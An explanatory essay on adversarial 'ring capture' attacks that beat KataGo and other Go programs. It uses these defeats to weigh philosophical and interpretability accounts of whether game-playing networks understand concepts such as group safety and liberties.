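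People can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then used its method himself. He built a small group for KataGo to surround, loosely encircled KataGo's surrounding stones, and closed in while KataGo played elsewhere. He won 14 of 15 games against what was then the strongest bot on KGS, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. In Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he called the method "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" and said a human could easily spot the danger.

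Pelrine then gave the bot a handicap, meaning extra stones on the board before the first move. He beat it when it had three, five and nine extra stones. For comparison, Lantz, in *go lives*, describes a game in which KataGo gave the top professional Shin Jinseo a two-stone handicap. Wang and colleagues write that a professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent virtually every time. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many gaps at move 141, and the bot could easily have saved its group or captured key stones around it. It did neither, and it resigned at move 227. So the attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves that the network happens to answer badly.

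The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), again by capturing rings. Both programs played at a superhuman level, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. A member of the team pointed out in an online discussion that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's best player would rank among the top 250 in the world, while this adversary loses to a weak amateur.

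Human players have been more successful than the adversary at using the attack against other programs. Wang and colleagues report that others have used it successfully against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. David Wu, who created KataGo, tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on ring positions and found that all three misjudged them badly. So the adversary probably transfers poorly because its attack is tuned to KataGo, not because other programs judge rings better.

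### From the defeat to the missing concept

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post that explains the attack to non-specialists, bases the sceptical argument on its author's experience of learning Go. For the author, this had largely meant getting better at recognising liberties, live groups and dead groups. Because Go has few concepts, the author had been "utterly certain" that AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion program, and its successors would have learned these robustly. The author concludes that they instead learned "something pretty similar" that was good enough in training but not under attack. A commenter on the post wrote that KataGo had learned a concept "arbitrarily close to, and yet distinct from" the real concept of liberties.

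Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Anyone who understands capture can apply it to a group of any shape, because the rule is the same for every shape.
2. KataGo regularly treats large rings as safe when they are in obvious danger.
3. Lack of search, a scoring technicality or one unlucky sequence of moves does not explain this.
4. So KataGo does not understand capture.

The first premise fits the way people learn the game. A beginner hears the rule once, perhaps with an example of two or three stones, and can then apply it to a ring she has never seen by looking for the empty points next to it. If she could do this for lines and clumps but not for rings, her teacher would suspect that she had learned a shortcut instead of the rule. A person who lost a ring this way once or twice would probably also ask what she had misunderstood. KataGo's weights do not change between games,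 so it can lose the same way again.

The games support the second and third premises well. The probing results concern only the network, but KataGo lost these games with its search running, at settings far above those at which people call it superhuman. A defender therefore can't reply that the sceptic has tested only part of the system.

KataGo's defeat seems to count against it mainly because such a weak player can bring it about. Every player has weaknesses, and Wang and colleagues assumed this because no one can play Go perfectly. They also used a great deal of computing power to find this particular weakness, which no one had exploited since KataGo's release in 2019. Commenters on the forum post discussed whether a computer with unlimited access to a simulated Magnus Carlsen, the strongest chess player of his time, could learn to beat him. One thought that it could, but that using the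 flaws it found would take a player of nearly Carlsen's own strength. If the adversary had beaten KataGo through deep and obscure tactics, its victories would have shown only that KataGo is not perfect.

The argument is weaker when it names the missing concept. KataGo's programmers supply liberty counts as part of the network's input, because Go programs had occasionally overlooked the capture of very large groups. KataGo can therefore almost certainly tell when a ring is down to its last liberty, and its estimates do usually collapse just before the capture. It goes wrong earlier, when the ring still has several liberties but will lose the race against the stones around it. Go players call the question of whether a group will survive its life and death, and humans also have to read ahead to answer it. The games show that KataGo cannot be trusted to answer it for large rings. That is enough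 to deny that it *robustly* understands the safety of groups, since rings are a recognisable class of cases. To conclude that it has no concept of capture at all, the sceptic needs the strongest form of the first premise, on which failing with rings means never having had the concept even for ordinary groups.

Even with this narrower conclusion, the defeats weaken a main support of the affirmative case, which is that the agreement between McGrath and colleagues' two training runs is a sign that chess itself leads strong players to human concepts. The forum post discusses a general version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because of the way the world is. But several Go programs make the same mistake. They share a training method and a type of network, and Wu suspects that such networks count the liberties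 of a ring more than once. Agreement between training runs may therefore show only that similar programs learn similar things, whether or not those things are human concepts.

Wang and colleagues do not draw the sceptic's conclusion. They write of "blind spots" and "vulnerabilities", and they describe KataGo's later training on ring positions as an attempt to improve its understanding of them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues show in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) that this training has narrowed the weakness without removing it, and Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with. Gleave and colleagues come closer to the sceptic when they warn that seemingly capable systems often learn "non-robust representations". But calling something a blind spot implies that the player judges most other positions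 well, as KataGo plainly does.

### The programs probed and the programs attacked

The best-known evidence for human concepts comes from AlphaZero's chess network, while the defeats are of KataGo and other Go programs. Lovering and colleagues probed a program that plays a third game, Hex. A network trained on one of these games cannot play another, so the chess probes do not show that KataGo has any concept, and Pelrine's wins do not show that AlphaZero's chess network lacks one. Wang and colleagues leave attacks on programs for other games to future work. They mention a DeepMind team that trained an opponent to beat a replica of AlphaZero, but also at Go. That opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

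Each side's best evidence therefore comes from a game where the other side has little. Sceptics about chess programs have to argue by analogy that a network trained in the same way as KataGo probably has similar gaps, while defenders of KataGo have to argue that if self-play produced human concepts in chess, it probably did so in Go. Probing a single program for a concept and attacking it on the same concept would be much more informative.

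Some work has come close. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed in whether a ring was complete, but they did not probe for human concepts. Haoxing Du, who had studied the inside of Leela Zero's policy network, commented under the forum post that she had not looked at this attack in particular. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests the same Go networks against Wang and colleagues' adversary and on their ability to recognise ladders. A ladder is a chase in which one side keeps threatening to capture on the next move while the other keeps escaping by a single step, often diagonally across the whole board. Recognising ladders, like recognising rings, requires information from distant parts of the board, but a network could handle ladders correctly and still misjudge rings.

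The closest case is ELF OpenGo. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) fitted linear probes to its policy network and to a weaker one trained on human games. They used 9,524 games, played on full-sized boards, that volunteer reviewers had commented on move by move. Some probes predicted whether simple rules would find a given pattern on the board, such as a ladder or an eye (an empty point surrounded by stones of one colour). Others predicted whether the reviewer's comment used a given Go term. The score is the probability that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For ELF OpenGo, the probes averaged 0.98 on the patterns and 0.70 on the terms.

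One superhuman program has decodable Go concepts, yet people have beaten it by capturing rings. This is a weaker counterexample than it appears to the inference from decodability and strength to robust understanding, because the patterns that Tomlin and colleagues decoded so well are not the ones that fail in the ring games. Those patterns are also visible on the raw board to anyone who applies a simple rule, and the probes found them mainly in the early layers, so decoding them gives little evidence of what the network has learned. The term closest to the failure is "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move, for which the probe scored only 0.73. Tomlin and colleagues attribute such middling scores partly to the reviewers, who often did not mention an atari that both players could see.

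In any case, the games Tomlin and colleagues used would barely have tested the probes on rings. Wu estimates that a large ring whose safety is in doubt arises in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, which would make fewer than ten in the collection. The study was published before the ring attack was known, so they had no reason to look for such positions. Nobody seems to have run the probes on them since, so it is unknown whether a probe for danger in ELF OpenGo's network would correctly detect danger to a ring while the program played elsewhere, or would miss it too.

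## The case that understanding is partial and comes in degrees

Defenders and sceptics could agree about every position in which KataGo goes wrong and still disagree about whether it understands capture. They may be trying to answer yes or no to a question about degree. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn describes the same disagreement about neural networks in general. Some people ask how the networks could achieve so much without genuine understanding, and others ask how they could fail at such easy things if they had any. He answers that a network's understanding can be real and still fail in some cases.

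### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn defines understanding as a relation between an agent and one property of a system. On this definition, one should ask whether KataGo understands a particular property of Go, such as which groups are safe, rather than whether it understands Go as a whole. He sets four conditions for such understanding.

The agent must contain an internal model adequate for its purpose. The model may simplify or distort, as long as it leads to reasonably accurate predictions of the property.

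The model must also track the property without merely memorising cases. Freeborn borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts a pattern in some data as real if one can describe it more briefly than by listing the data. In symbols, a rule $H$ compresses the data $D$ only if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the rule, $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of whatever one has to add to recover the data, and $L(D)$ is the length of the full list. A table of every group in KataGo's training games, marked safe or unsafe, would fail this test, whereas a rule about liberties could pass it. But a short rule can also exploit an accident of the training data, so Freeborn proposes a test of stability as well:

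$$\hat{p}(S,\omega) \approx \hat{p}(S,\pi(\omega))$$

Here $\hat{p}(S,\omega)$ is the prediction that system $S$ makes in situation $\omega$, and $\pi$ is any change that preserves the property. Such a change should leave the prediction roughly the same. In Go, rotating the board by 90 degrees is one such change. So is bending a long group into a ring, as long as this doesn't affect whether the opponent can capture it.

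The model must also have connections to its subject, which Freeborn calls bridge principles. For a Go program, these include how it encodes the board as numbers and how it turns its output into a move. The designers have to settle them before anyone looks at the results, and the system has to apply them without outside help. Otherwise an investigator could make almost any system seem to understand by choosing a flattering interpretation of its activity.

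Lastly, the agent itself must be able to use the model to make its predictions. A probe that researchers fit afterwards is not part of the agent, so the chess probes don't show whether the agent meets this condition.

Understanding in this sense increases as the model becomes more compact and as its predictions hold up under a wider range of changes. Freeborn illustrates this with the study of the planets. Tycho Brahe could forecast the position of Mars a short way ahead from his records, Kepler derived such positions from an ellipse, and Newton derived the ellipse from a law of force. All three understood something about the orbit, and each understood more than his predecessor. Freeborn gives no formula for combining compactness with stability, so his account cannot always rank two systems when one has the shorter rule and the other has the more widely reliable one.

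Freeborn calls his notion of understanding deliberately thin. It does not require being able to put what one understands into words. A chess grandmaster relies largely on recognising patterns that she could not fully describe, and Freeborn counts this as understanding.

### What the Othello experiments support

Freeborn's main game example is Othello, in which players put discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any enemy discs trapped in a line between two of their own. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. They gave it neither a board nor the rules. Probes could still read the state of each square from its activations, with error rates as low as about 2%, while similar probes failed on an untrained network.

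Freeborn takes this result to show mainly that the information is present, and turns to interventions for evidence that the model uses it. Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, and the model's predictions shifted to moves legal on that board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised sequences of moves. Freeborn concludes that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the state of the board.

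The conclusion concerns only the rules of Othello, because the researchers tested whether Othello-GPT's moves were legal, not whether they were good. One version had learned from games in which both sides moved at random. The evidence for KataGo is nearly the reverse, since nobody doubts its strength but researchers have hardly tested its internal variables by intervention.

### Why a network might learn in fragments

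Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep learning systems often acquire real understanding, but typically as a patchwork of locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. He expects this to take several forms. The network's internal quantities may not match the natural variables of the subject. In Othello-GPT, for example, linear probes did badly at classifying pieces as "black" or "white" but succeeded once Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours". The network may use separate rules for different cases, and a small change to the input may turn a case it handles well into one it handles badly. It may rely on a cue that accompanies the relevant property only in the training data. Or it may blend several factors so thoroughly that it cannot reuse any of them separately.

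Freeborn gives three reasons why such patchworks are common. A large network is flexible enough to fit its training data in many piecemeal ways. Training improves the network in small steps, which tend to reach a workable patchwork before a unified rule. Once the patchwork makes few errors, training exerts little pressure to reorganise it. This last reason fits self-play well, since a general rule would do little to improve a program that already judges nearly all the groups in its own games correctly.

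He also borrows a term from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" when evidence for one part of it lends no support to the other parts. If KataGo's knowledge of capture is monstrous in this sense, then thousands of correct judgements about compact groups, or a probe's high score on ordinary positions, would be almost no evidence that it understands rings. Inferring robust understanding from decodable concepts assumes that success in common cases is evidence about rare ones, and the fracture hypothesis gives a reason to doubt this assumption for networks in particular.

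### Three tiers of understanding in language models

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes kinds of understanding by the internal mechanisms each requires, whereas Freeborn measures how much a system understands.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding. A network has it when a single internal feature, usually a direction in its activations, unites the different appearances of one thing. The evidence must show that the feature responds to the thing in its various forms, responds to little else as strongly, and affects what the model does. Beckmann and Queloz's example, which meets all three requirements, is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures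 of it, and only the bridge produced the strongest responses. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

Understanding the state of the world is the middle tier. The network has to connect its features into facts and, in more demanding cases, keep those facts up to date. Othello-GPT is again the main example, but Beckmann and Queloz add a complication. Nanda and colleagues found that the model seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game, and suggested that simpler rules of thumb become good enough by then. So the network can represent something accurately but use that representation more in some phases of the game than in others.

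Principled understanding, the highest tier, requires a compact procedure in place of a store of separate cases. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on part of the addition table modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers traced this to a circuit that treats numbers as rotations of a circle. By disabling the circuit and, separately, everything else, they measured how much of the performance came from the general procedure and how much from memorised sums. The evidence for this tier is therefore both an identified mechanism and good results on new cases.

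The conceptual tier carries over easily to a game network, since researchers can probe for a concept, check that the feature does not respond to similar situations where the concept is absent, and intervene on it. The middle tier fits less well. Othello-GPT had to reconstruct a board it was never given, but a Go network receives the board as its input. A comparable achievement would be to represent facts that the input does not show directly, such as which groups will survive. For the highest tier, researchers could look for a circuit that determines whether a group will survive, whatever its shape. But they might find none even in an excellent player, because the answer often depends on reading ahead, and there may be no short procedure for it like the one for modular addition.

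Beckmann and Queloz also warn that language models run many mechanisms side by side, some sound and some shallow. In one case, a model contained a circuit that correctly processed the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the statements overpowered it. Because both kinds of mechanism can produce the same answers, Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even wide success does not show which kind was at work. If the same is true of game networks, a superhuman win rate cannot show whether sound or shallow mechanisms produced the wins.

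### A player that misjudges only large rings

Neither Freeborn nor Beckmann and Queloz discuss Go programs' failures with rings, so applying their accounts to this case goes beyond what they claim. Suppose a program judges the safety of every group correctly except for large rings, which it treats as safe until just before the opponent captures them. KataGo seems to be roughly like this, though less tidy.

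The program meets most of Freeborn's conditions. Its model is adequate for nearly all games, it constantly faces new positions and so cannot be relying on memory alone, and it uses the model to choose its moves. It fails the stability condition because closing a group into a ring changes its judgement even when the group's real prospects stay the same. On his account, the program would therefore have considerable but fractured understanding of which groups are safe.

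On Beckmann and Queloz's scheme, the failure already appears at the lowest tier. A feature for "this group is in danger" should unite all the ways a group can be in danger, and this one misses a whole class of them. The program also falls short of principled understanding, which would require a procedure that works for groups of every shape. On both accounts, the program is still competent elsewhere despite the ring failures, but that competence is not robust.

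However, they suggest different explanations of what goes wrong inside the program. On the natural reading of Freeborn's hypothesis, the patchwork has no piece that covers rings. Beckmann and Queloz's work on language models raises the possibility that the program has a sound procedure for rings, but a cruder one, such as "large connected groups are safe", overrides it. Researchers could test this by disabling the cruder mechanism. If the program then began to save its rings, the sound procedure must already have been there. If the program played no better, or got worse, a missing piece would be the more likely explanation.

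The accounts also differ on what does the understanding. For Freeborn, it is often the whole system as people use it, which for KataGo would include the tree search. KataGo lost to the adversary somewhat less often when it used a great deal of search, so on this view the whole program understands the safety of rings slightly better than the network alone does. Beckmann and Queloz look for mechanisms inside a network, and their scheme has no obvious place for a search that runs outside the network.

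### Evans's generality constraint

A stricter tradition holds that someone who can apply a concept only to some of the things she can think about does not really have the concept. Its best-known statement is the generality constraint, which the philosopher Gareth Evans set out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, anyone who can think that $a$ is $F$ must also be able to think that $b$ is $F$, for any suitable object $b$ she can think of, and that $a$ is $G$, for any suitable property $G$ she has a concept of. "Suitable" excludes nonsense, such as the thought that the number seven is in danger of capture. So if a player can think that two stones are in danger, and can also think about a certain ring, she must be able to think that the ring is in danger.

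Evans's constraint is about which thoughts a player can have, whether or not they are true. So KataGo doesn't fail it merely because it applies its supposed concept to compact groups but not to rings, as the sceptic might argue. Evans does not require the player to avoid mistakes, and something that nobody could misapply would hardly count as a concept. A beginner who wrongly believes that her ring is safe has still considered whether it is safe.

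*How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, a 2019 paper on a simple artificial learner, shows how one might apply the constraint to a machine. The learner represents a variable only if it is strongly disposed to assign each object that it can represent one of the variable's values. The assigned values need not be correct. The paper claims only that the learner partly meets Evans's constraint, and compares this to Peter Carruthers's view that partial generality is enough for conceptual thought.

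For KataGo, then, the question is whether the network wrongly classifies a ring as safe or has no variable for danger that extends to large rings. It can apparently represent immediate danger to a ring, but it is harder to say whether it can represent the earlier, less obvious danger. One could find the direction in its activations that marks danger to ordinary groups, artificially raise it for a threatened ring, and see whether the network then favours the move that saves it. If it does, the rest of the network can use the information that a ring is in danger, and the fault lies in how the network assesses the ring's safety. This test would only approximate what Evans had in mind, because a person can entertain a thought without believing it, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a network.

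Evans and the graded view conflict if a network has one detector for danger to small clumps, another for danger to lines, and nothing shared between them. Freeborn would still credit the network with partial understanding of danger. Evans's constraint implies that it has at most several narrow concepts and lacks the concept of danger, because it has nothing general to apply to a new shape. A partial grasp of one concept could produce exactly the same moves as a full grasp of several narrower ones, so researchers could tell them apart only by examining the network.

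Some philosophers think Evans required too much. *The Generality of Particular Thought* objects to two arguments for his strong version and defends a weaker one, which requires only that a thinker can combine a concept with a reasonable range of others. The sceptic can reply that any reasonable range for "in danger of capture" includes rings, since the rules treat them like all other groups. But ranges can be wider or narrower, so the weaker version allows for the degrees of understanding that the strict view was meant to exclude.

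Strict criteria can also give mixed results. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) turns the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criteria for concepts into separate tests. The networks it examines pass several of the key tests but fail those on causality. By Fodor's standard they presumably lack concepts, but a defender of the graded view would point to the tests they passed.

### Whether a graded account can be wrong

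The obvious objection to the graded view is that no result could count against it, because it fits success and failure equally well and so predicts neither. A proponent can say that a program understands the danger when it saves its ring, and that its understanding is fractured at that point when it loses the ring.

Freeborn offers some material for a reply to this objection, though he does not address it directly. He says that the forms of fracture are predictable, and that a network is more likely to find a unified rule when training favours simplicity and the subject contains a simple regularity that the network can represent. In the modular addition experiments, a penalty on large weights pushed the network towards simplicity, and without it the network went on memorising.

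Go shows how loose these conditions still are. The training loss for AlphaZero-style programs also penalises large weights, and the rule of capture is very simple, so one might have expected a unified grasp of capture. A defender can answer that the penalty was too weak, that whether a group will survive is much more complicated than the rule of capture, or that the network cannot easily carry information around a large ring. These answers are plausible, but they all come after the failure. Researchers had found the ring attack years before Freeborn published his hypothesis, so it does not count as a successful prediction of the graded account.

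To answer the objection, a defender has to say in advance where competence will fail. This includes fixing the range of changes for the stability test before seeing how the program performs. Freeborn acknowledges that what counts as a harmless change depends on one's interests, which would let a defender exclude rings as soon as they caused trouble. The rules of Go provide an independent standard because they determine whether a change to a group affects its safety.

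She also has to name a cause of the fracture, since different causes lead to different predictions. If the network has trouble passing information over long distances, it should misjudge long open chains about as often as it misjudges rings of the same length. If it counts a ring's liberties more than once, as Wu suspects, it should misjudge the rings but not the chains. If the only problem is that large rings are rare in self-play, it should do just as badly with other shapes that are equally rare and equally hard to judge.

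## Whether the decoded variable is the human concept or a near match

A probe that decodes "this group is in danger" from a Go network may be picking up only a near match to the human concept, such as a variable that marks every endangered group except those that form large rings. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence from positions where they differ or evidence about how the network computes the variable.

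### Coverage and completeness

A variable covers a concept if it takes the right value in every case, however rare. This could be called completeness, but researchers also use that word for whether a set of concepts accounts for what a network does. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Yeh, Kim and colleagues call a set of concepts complete if their values are enough to recover the network's predictions.

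To measure this, they cut the network $f$ at an intermediate layer. The layers before the cut turn an input $\mathbf{x}$ into activations, and the rest of the network, $h$, turns the activations into a probability for each possible answer. Each concept is a direction in the activations, and $v_{\mathbf{c}}(\mathbf{x})$ records how strongly the activations for $\mathbf{x}$ point in each of these directions. Yeh and colleagues fit a function $g$ that rebuilds activations from these values alone, feed the result to $h$, and see how much accuracy survives:

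$$\eta_f(\mathbf{c}_1,\dots,\mathbf{c}_m)=\frac{\sup_g \Pr_{\mathbf{x},y\sim V}\left[y=\arg\max_{y'}h_{y'}\big(g(v_{\mathbf{c}}(\mathbf{x}))\big)\right]-a_r}{\Pr_{\mathbf{x},y\sim V}\left[y=\arg\max_{y'}f_{y'}(\mathbf{x})\right]-a_r}$$

Here $V$ is a set of labelled examples, $y$ is the correct answer for $\mathbf{x}$, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The numerator uses the best available $g$. A score of 1 means that predictions from the concepts alone are as accurate as the full network's, and a score of 0 means that they are no more accurate than random guessing.

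In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the output depends only on whether an odd or an even number of $m$ concepts apply, so every concept matters. Each concept applies half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows only $m-1$ of the values can still only guess the output, so the score is 0 until the last concept is added, when it rises to 1.

Neither coverage nor completeness implies the other. A chess network could have a flawless variable for "the queen can be captured", but that concept alone would explain little of its play. A complete set can consist of near matches instead of the human concepts themselves. If KataGo chooses its moves with a faulty variable for the safety of groups, that variable explains those moves better than the correct concept does, because someone using the correct concept would wrongly expect KataGo to save its rings.

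Even a set of concepts with a score of 1 could lead to mistakes in different positions from the network's, because the formula compares only overall accuracy. The score also depends on how much computation $g$ is allowed to do. Yeh and colleagues used a small network with 500 hidden units for $g$. With no limit on $g$, a list of the stones' positions would be close to complete, since $g$ could repeat the early layers' computation.

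### What average accuracy leaves out

Whether KataGo has the human concept of a safe group depends on which cases the decoded variable covers, and a probe's average accuracy is very weak evidence about rare cases. If a large ring whose safety is in doubt arises in one game in 1,000, the upper end of Wu's estimate, and stays on the board for a tenth of that game, then one position in 10,000 contains such a ring. A test set of 30,000 positions, the size that McGrath and colleagues used for chess, would contain about three of them, with a one in twenty chance of containing none.

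A probe that failed on all three would lose 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Nobody would notice, because the accuracy of a probe that is right 95% of the time, measured on 30,000 positions, varies by chance with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. Balancing the classes, as McGrath and colleagues did for yes-or-no concepts, does not help, because it equalises the numbers of endangered and safe groups without accounting for their shapes.

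The completeness score has the same blind spot. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a simple form of it for the case in which one concept $c$ and the network's prediction $h$ can each be only $+1$ or $-1$. The part of the score that depends on the concept is then

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell=1,-1}\big|\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)\mid c(x)=\ell]\big|\cdot\Pr(c(x)=\ell)$$

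The first factor in each term measures how strongly the concept's value determines the prediction, and the second is how often the concept has that value. If a concept applies in one position in 10,000, the term for those positions adds at most 0.00005, even if the concept determines the network's output in all of them.

A separate score for rings would reveal the gap, but a researcher would compute one only after suspecting that rings were special. There may be other such classes of position that nobody suspects.

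### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke stated the general problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. All her answers agree with addition, but they agree equally well with a function that Kripke calls "quus":

$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Her past answers don't show which function she was following, and more answers would only move the problem to larger numbers, because any finite list of answers fits many rules. A probe's test set is also a finite list, and "in danger, unless it is a large ring" fits it about as well as "in danger" does.

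For a network, a rule's simplicity depends on how easily the layers can compute it and how easily training can find it. A rule that looks contrived to a person, as quus does, may be the easy one for a network, so we can't reject it just because a different rule seems simpler to us.

Knowing how a network computes its variable would help more, because researchers could then work out the variable's value in positions that nobody has tried. Kripke would not accept this as a full answer. He argues that a machine's construction determines what it will output but not what it *should* output, since any machine can malfunction. This objection has less force in Go because the game's rules determine which groups the opponent can capture. Researchers can therefore compare the network's variable with the facts without first deciding which rule the network was following.

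### How message passing could miscount a ring

KataGo's developer, Wu, proposed a mechanism of this kind in the forum discussion of the ring attack. Information in a convolutional network moves across the board one step at a time. Wu suggests that training led some of the network's channels (a channel holds one number for each point of the board) to pass liberty counts along connected stones. For example, a stone with one liberty of its own that receives a count of 3 from the east passes a count of 4 to the west.

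A toy example shows why this would work for some groups and fail for others. It illustrates the idea and does not describe KataGo's actual weights. Number twelve connected stones from 1 to 12, and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, assuming that no liberty touches two stones. In every round, each stone passes on its own liberties plus whatever it received from behind in the round before. The counts arriving at stone $i$ from its two sides are therefore

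$$r_i(t)=\ell_{i-1}+r_{i-1}(t-1),\qquad s_i(t)=\ell_{i+1}+s_{i+1}(t-1)$$

Both $r_i(t)$ and $s_i(t)$ start at zero, and the stone's estimate for the whole group is $\ell_i+r_i(t)+s_i(t)$. In this example, stones 3 and 8 have one liberty each and the others have none, so the true total is 2. The table gives the estimate at stone 1, first when the stones form an open chain and then when stone 12 also touches stone 1.

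| Rounds | Open chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 24 | 2 | 8 |

On the open chain, the liberty at stone 3 reaches stone 1 after two rounds and the one at stone 8 after seven. Nothing more can arrive, so the estimate stays at 2. On the ring, both liberties reach stone 1 from both directions on every lap. If the group has $L$ liberties, the estimate after $k$ full laps is $\ell_i+2kL$, which gives 8 here after two laps. Stopping early would not solve the problem, because after six rounds the estimate happens to be correct on the ring but is still 1 on the open chain.

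The method also works for groups that branch. Each stone sends each neighbour its own liberties plus everything received from its other neighbours, and each liberty counts once as long as no branch leads back to the start. To handle rings, the messages would need to record where each liberty came from. Wu thinks this would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, with almost no benefit in ordinary games. He expects no trouble with very small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, because they are extremely common and a few layers can take in the whole shape. The example here uses twelve stones only to keep the arithmetic short.

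If KataGo works this way, its count is a near match for the number of liberties, but predictably too high on groups that close on themselves. That fits the lost games, in which KataGo treated doomed rings as safe. The same process could also count one eye as two by going round a ring twice, and a group with two eyes is permanently alive. Overcounted eyes would explain KataGo's near-certainty better than overcounted liberties would, since a group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes.

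Two features of KataGo complicate this account. Its input already includes liberty counts, so the network probably gets a less direct quantity wrong, such as the number of moves an opponent would need to complete a capture. KataGo also has ways to share information beyond neighbouring points. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes layers that take the average and maximum of a channel over the whole board and make the results available at every point. But an average over the board does not record which liberties belong to which group, so these layers would not easily correct the count for a particular ring.

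### Positions that differ only in whether the ring is closed

Wu found some evidence for his account by editing positions. KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring, even if he kept the inner group surrounded and preserved the other tactical features. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside or shared with the inner group.

A participant in the discussion doubted that double counting fully explained the error, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems with liberties in the interior of a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo solves such problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so the ring must be what matters. The reply is convincing about what triggers the error but less informative about the mechanism, since any method that breaks down on closed shapes would produce the same pattern.

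Wang and colleagues looked for the difference inside the network. They took positions with a ring and broke or opened the ring with as small a change as possible, either switching the colour of one or two stones or moving one stone by a space. In a pair they constructed by hand, the change did not affect the score, the fate of any group, any liberty count or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently.

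The activations were fairly similar until layer 26, where two or three of the 256 channels differed sharply across the entire board. The same channels differed, but more faintly, in a pair of positions where the ring was safe either way. They did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the altered stone was irrelevant. Wang and colleagues then compared two versions of the network on the same ring position, from before and after KataGo began to train on rings. The training had changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

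These channels respond to something connected with closed rings, but the error may start in an earlier layer. The version trained on rings gradually diverged from the older one after about layer 11, with pronounced differences around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22, so Wang and colleagues caution that layer 26 may not contain the root cause. If the network were counting its way round a ring, the count should appear first at the ring's own stones and grow from layer to layer. A difference across the whole board looks more like a later summary, perhaps of who is winning, which would change along with the network's evaluation of the ring. The pair with the safe ring is some evidence against this reading, but it is only one pair.

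The differences in activations between closed and open groups also don't show that KataGo has a variable for "this group is a ring". A faulty count would produce them even if nothing in the network represented closure. They are therefore consistent with *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, which concludes that Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the broad outline of his account, which is that rings are hard for convolutional networks and that training games contain too few rings to make a better method worth learning. Later work supports the claim about rare training cases more than the claim about convolution.

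KataGo's developers began running a small fraction of self-play games, well under 1%, from positions with rings already on the board. Within two months, Wu saw dramatic changes in the network's predictions for many such positions, as one would expect if it had previously trained on too few of them. But the network still evaluated some rings incorrectly. Tseng and colleagues report in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that a new adversary used a larger, more oblong ring to beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

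Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training in which an adversary and a KataGo network took turns adapting to each other. The attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the small group inside it. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against, but the network's defences did not carry over smoothly from one to the next. If training had replaced a faulty count with a correct one, these details should hardly have mattered. It seems more likely that the network learned to handle more kinds of ring, which makes its variable a closer match to the human concept but still not the same.

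To test the role of convolution, Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, a network in which information can cross the board in a single layer. Wu had written that he had no idea whether such a network would do better. The team estimates that the program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move. With 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it, which again won by capturing rings. The team concludes that convolution is not the cause, but allows that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem.

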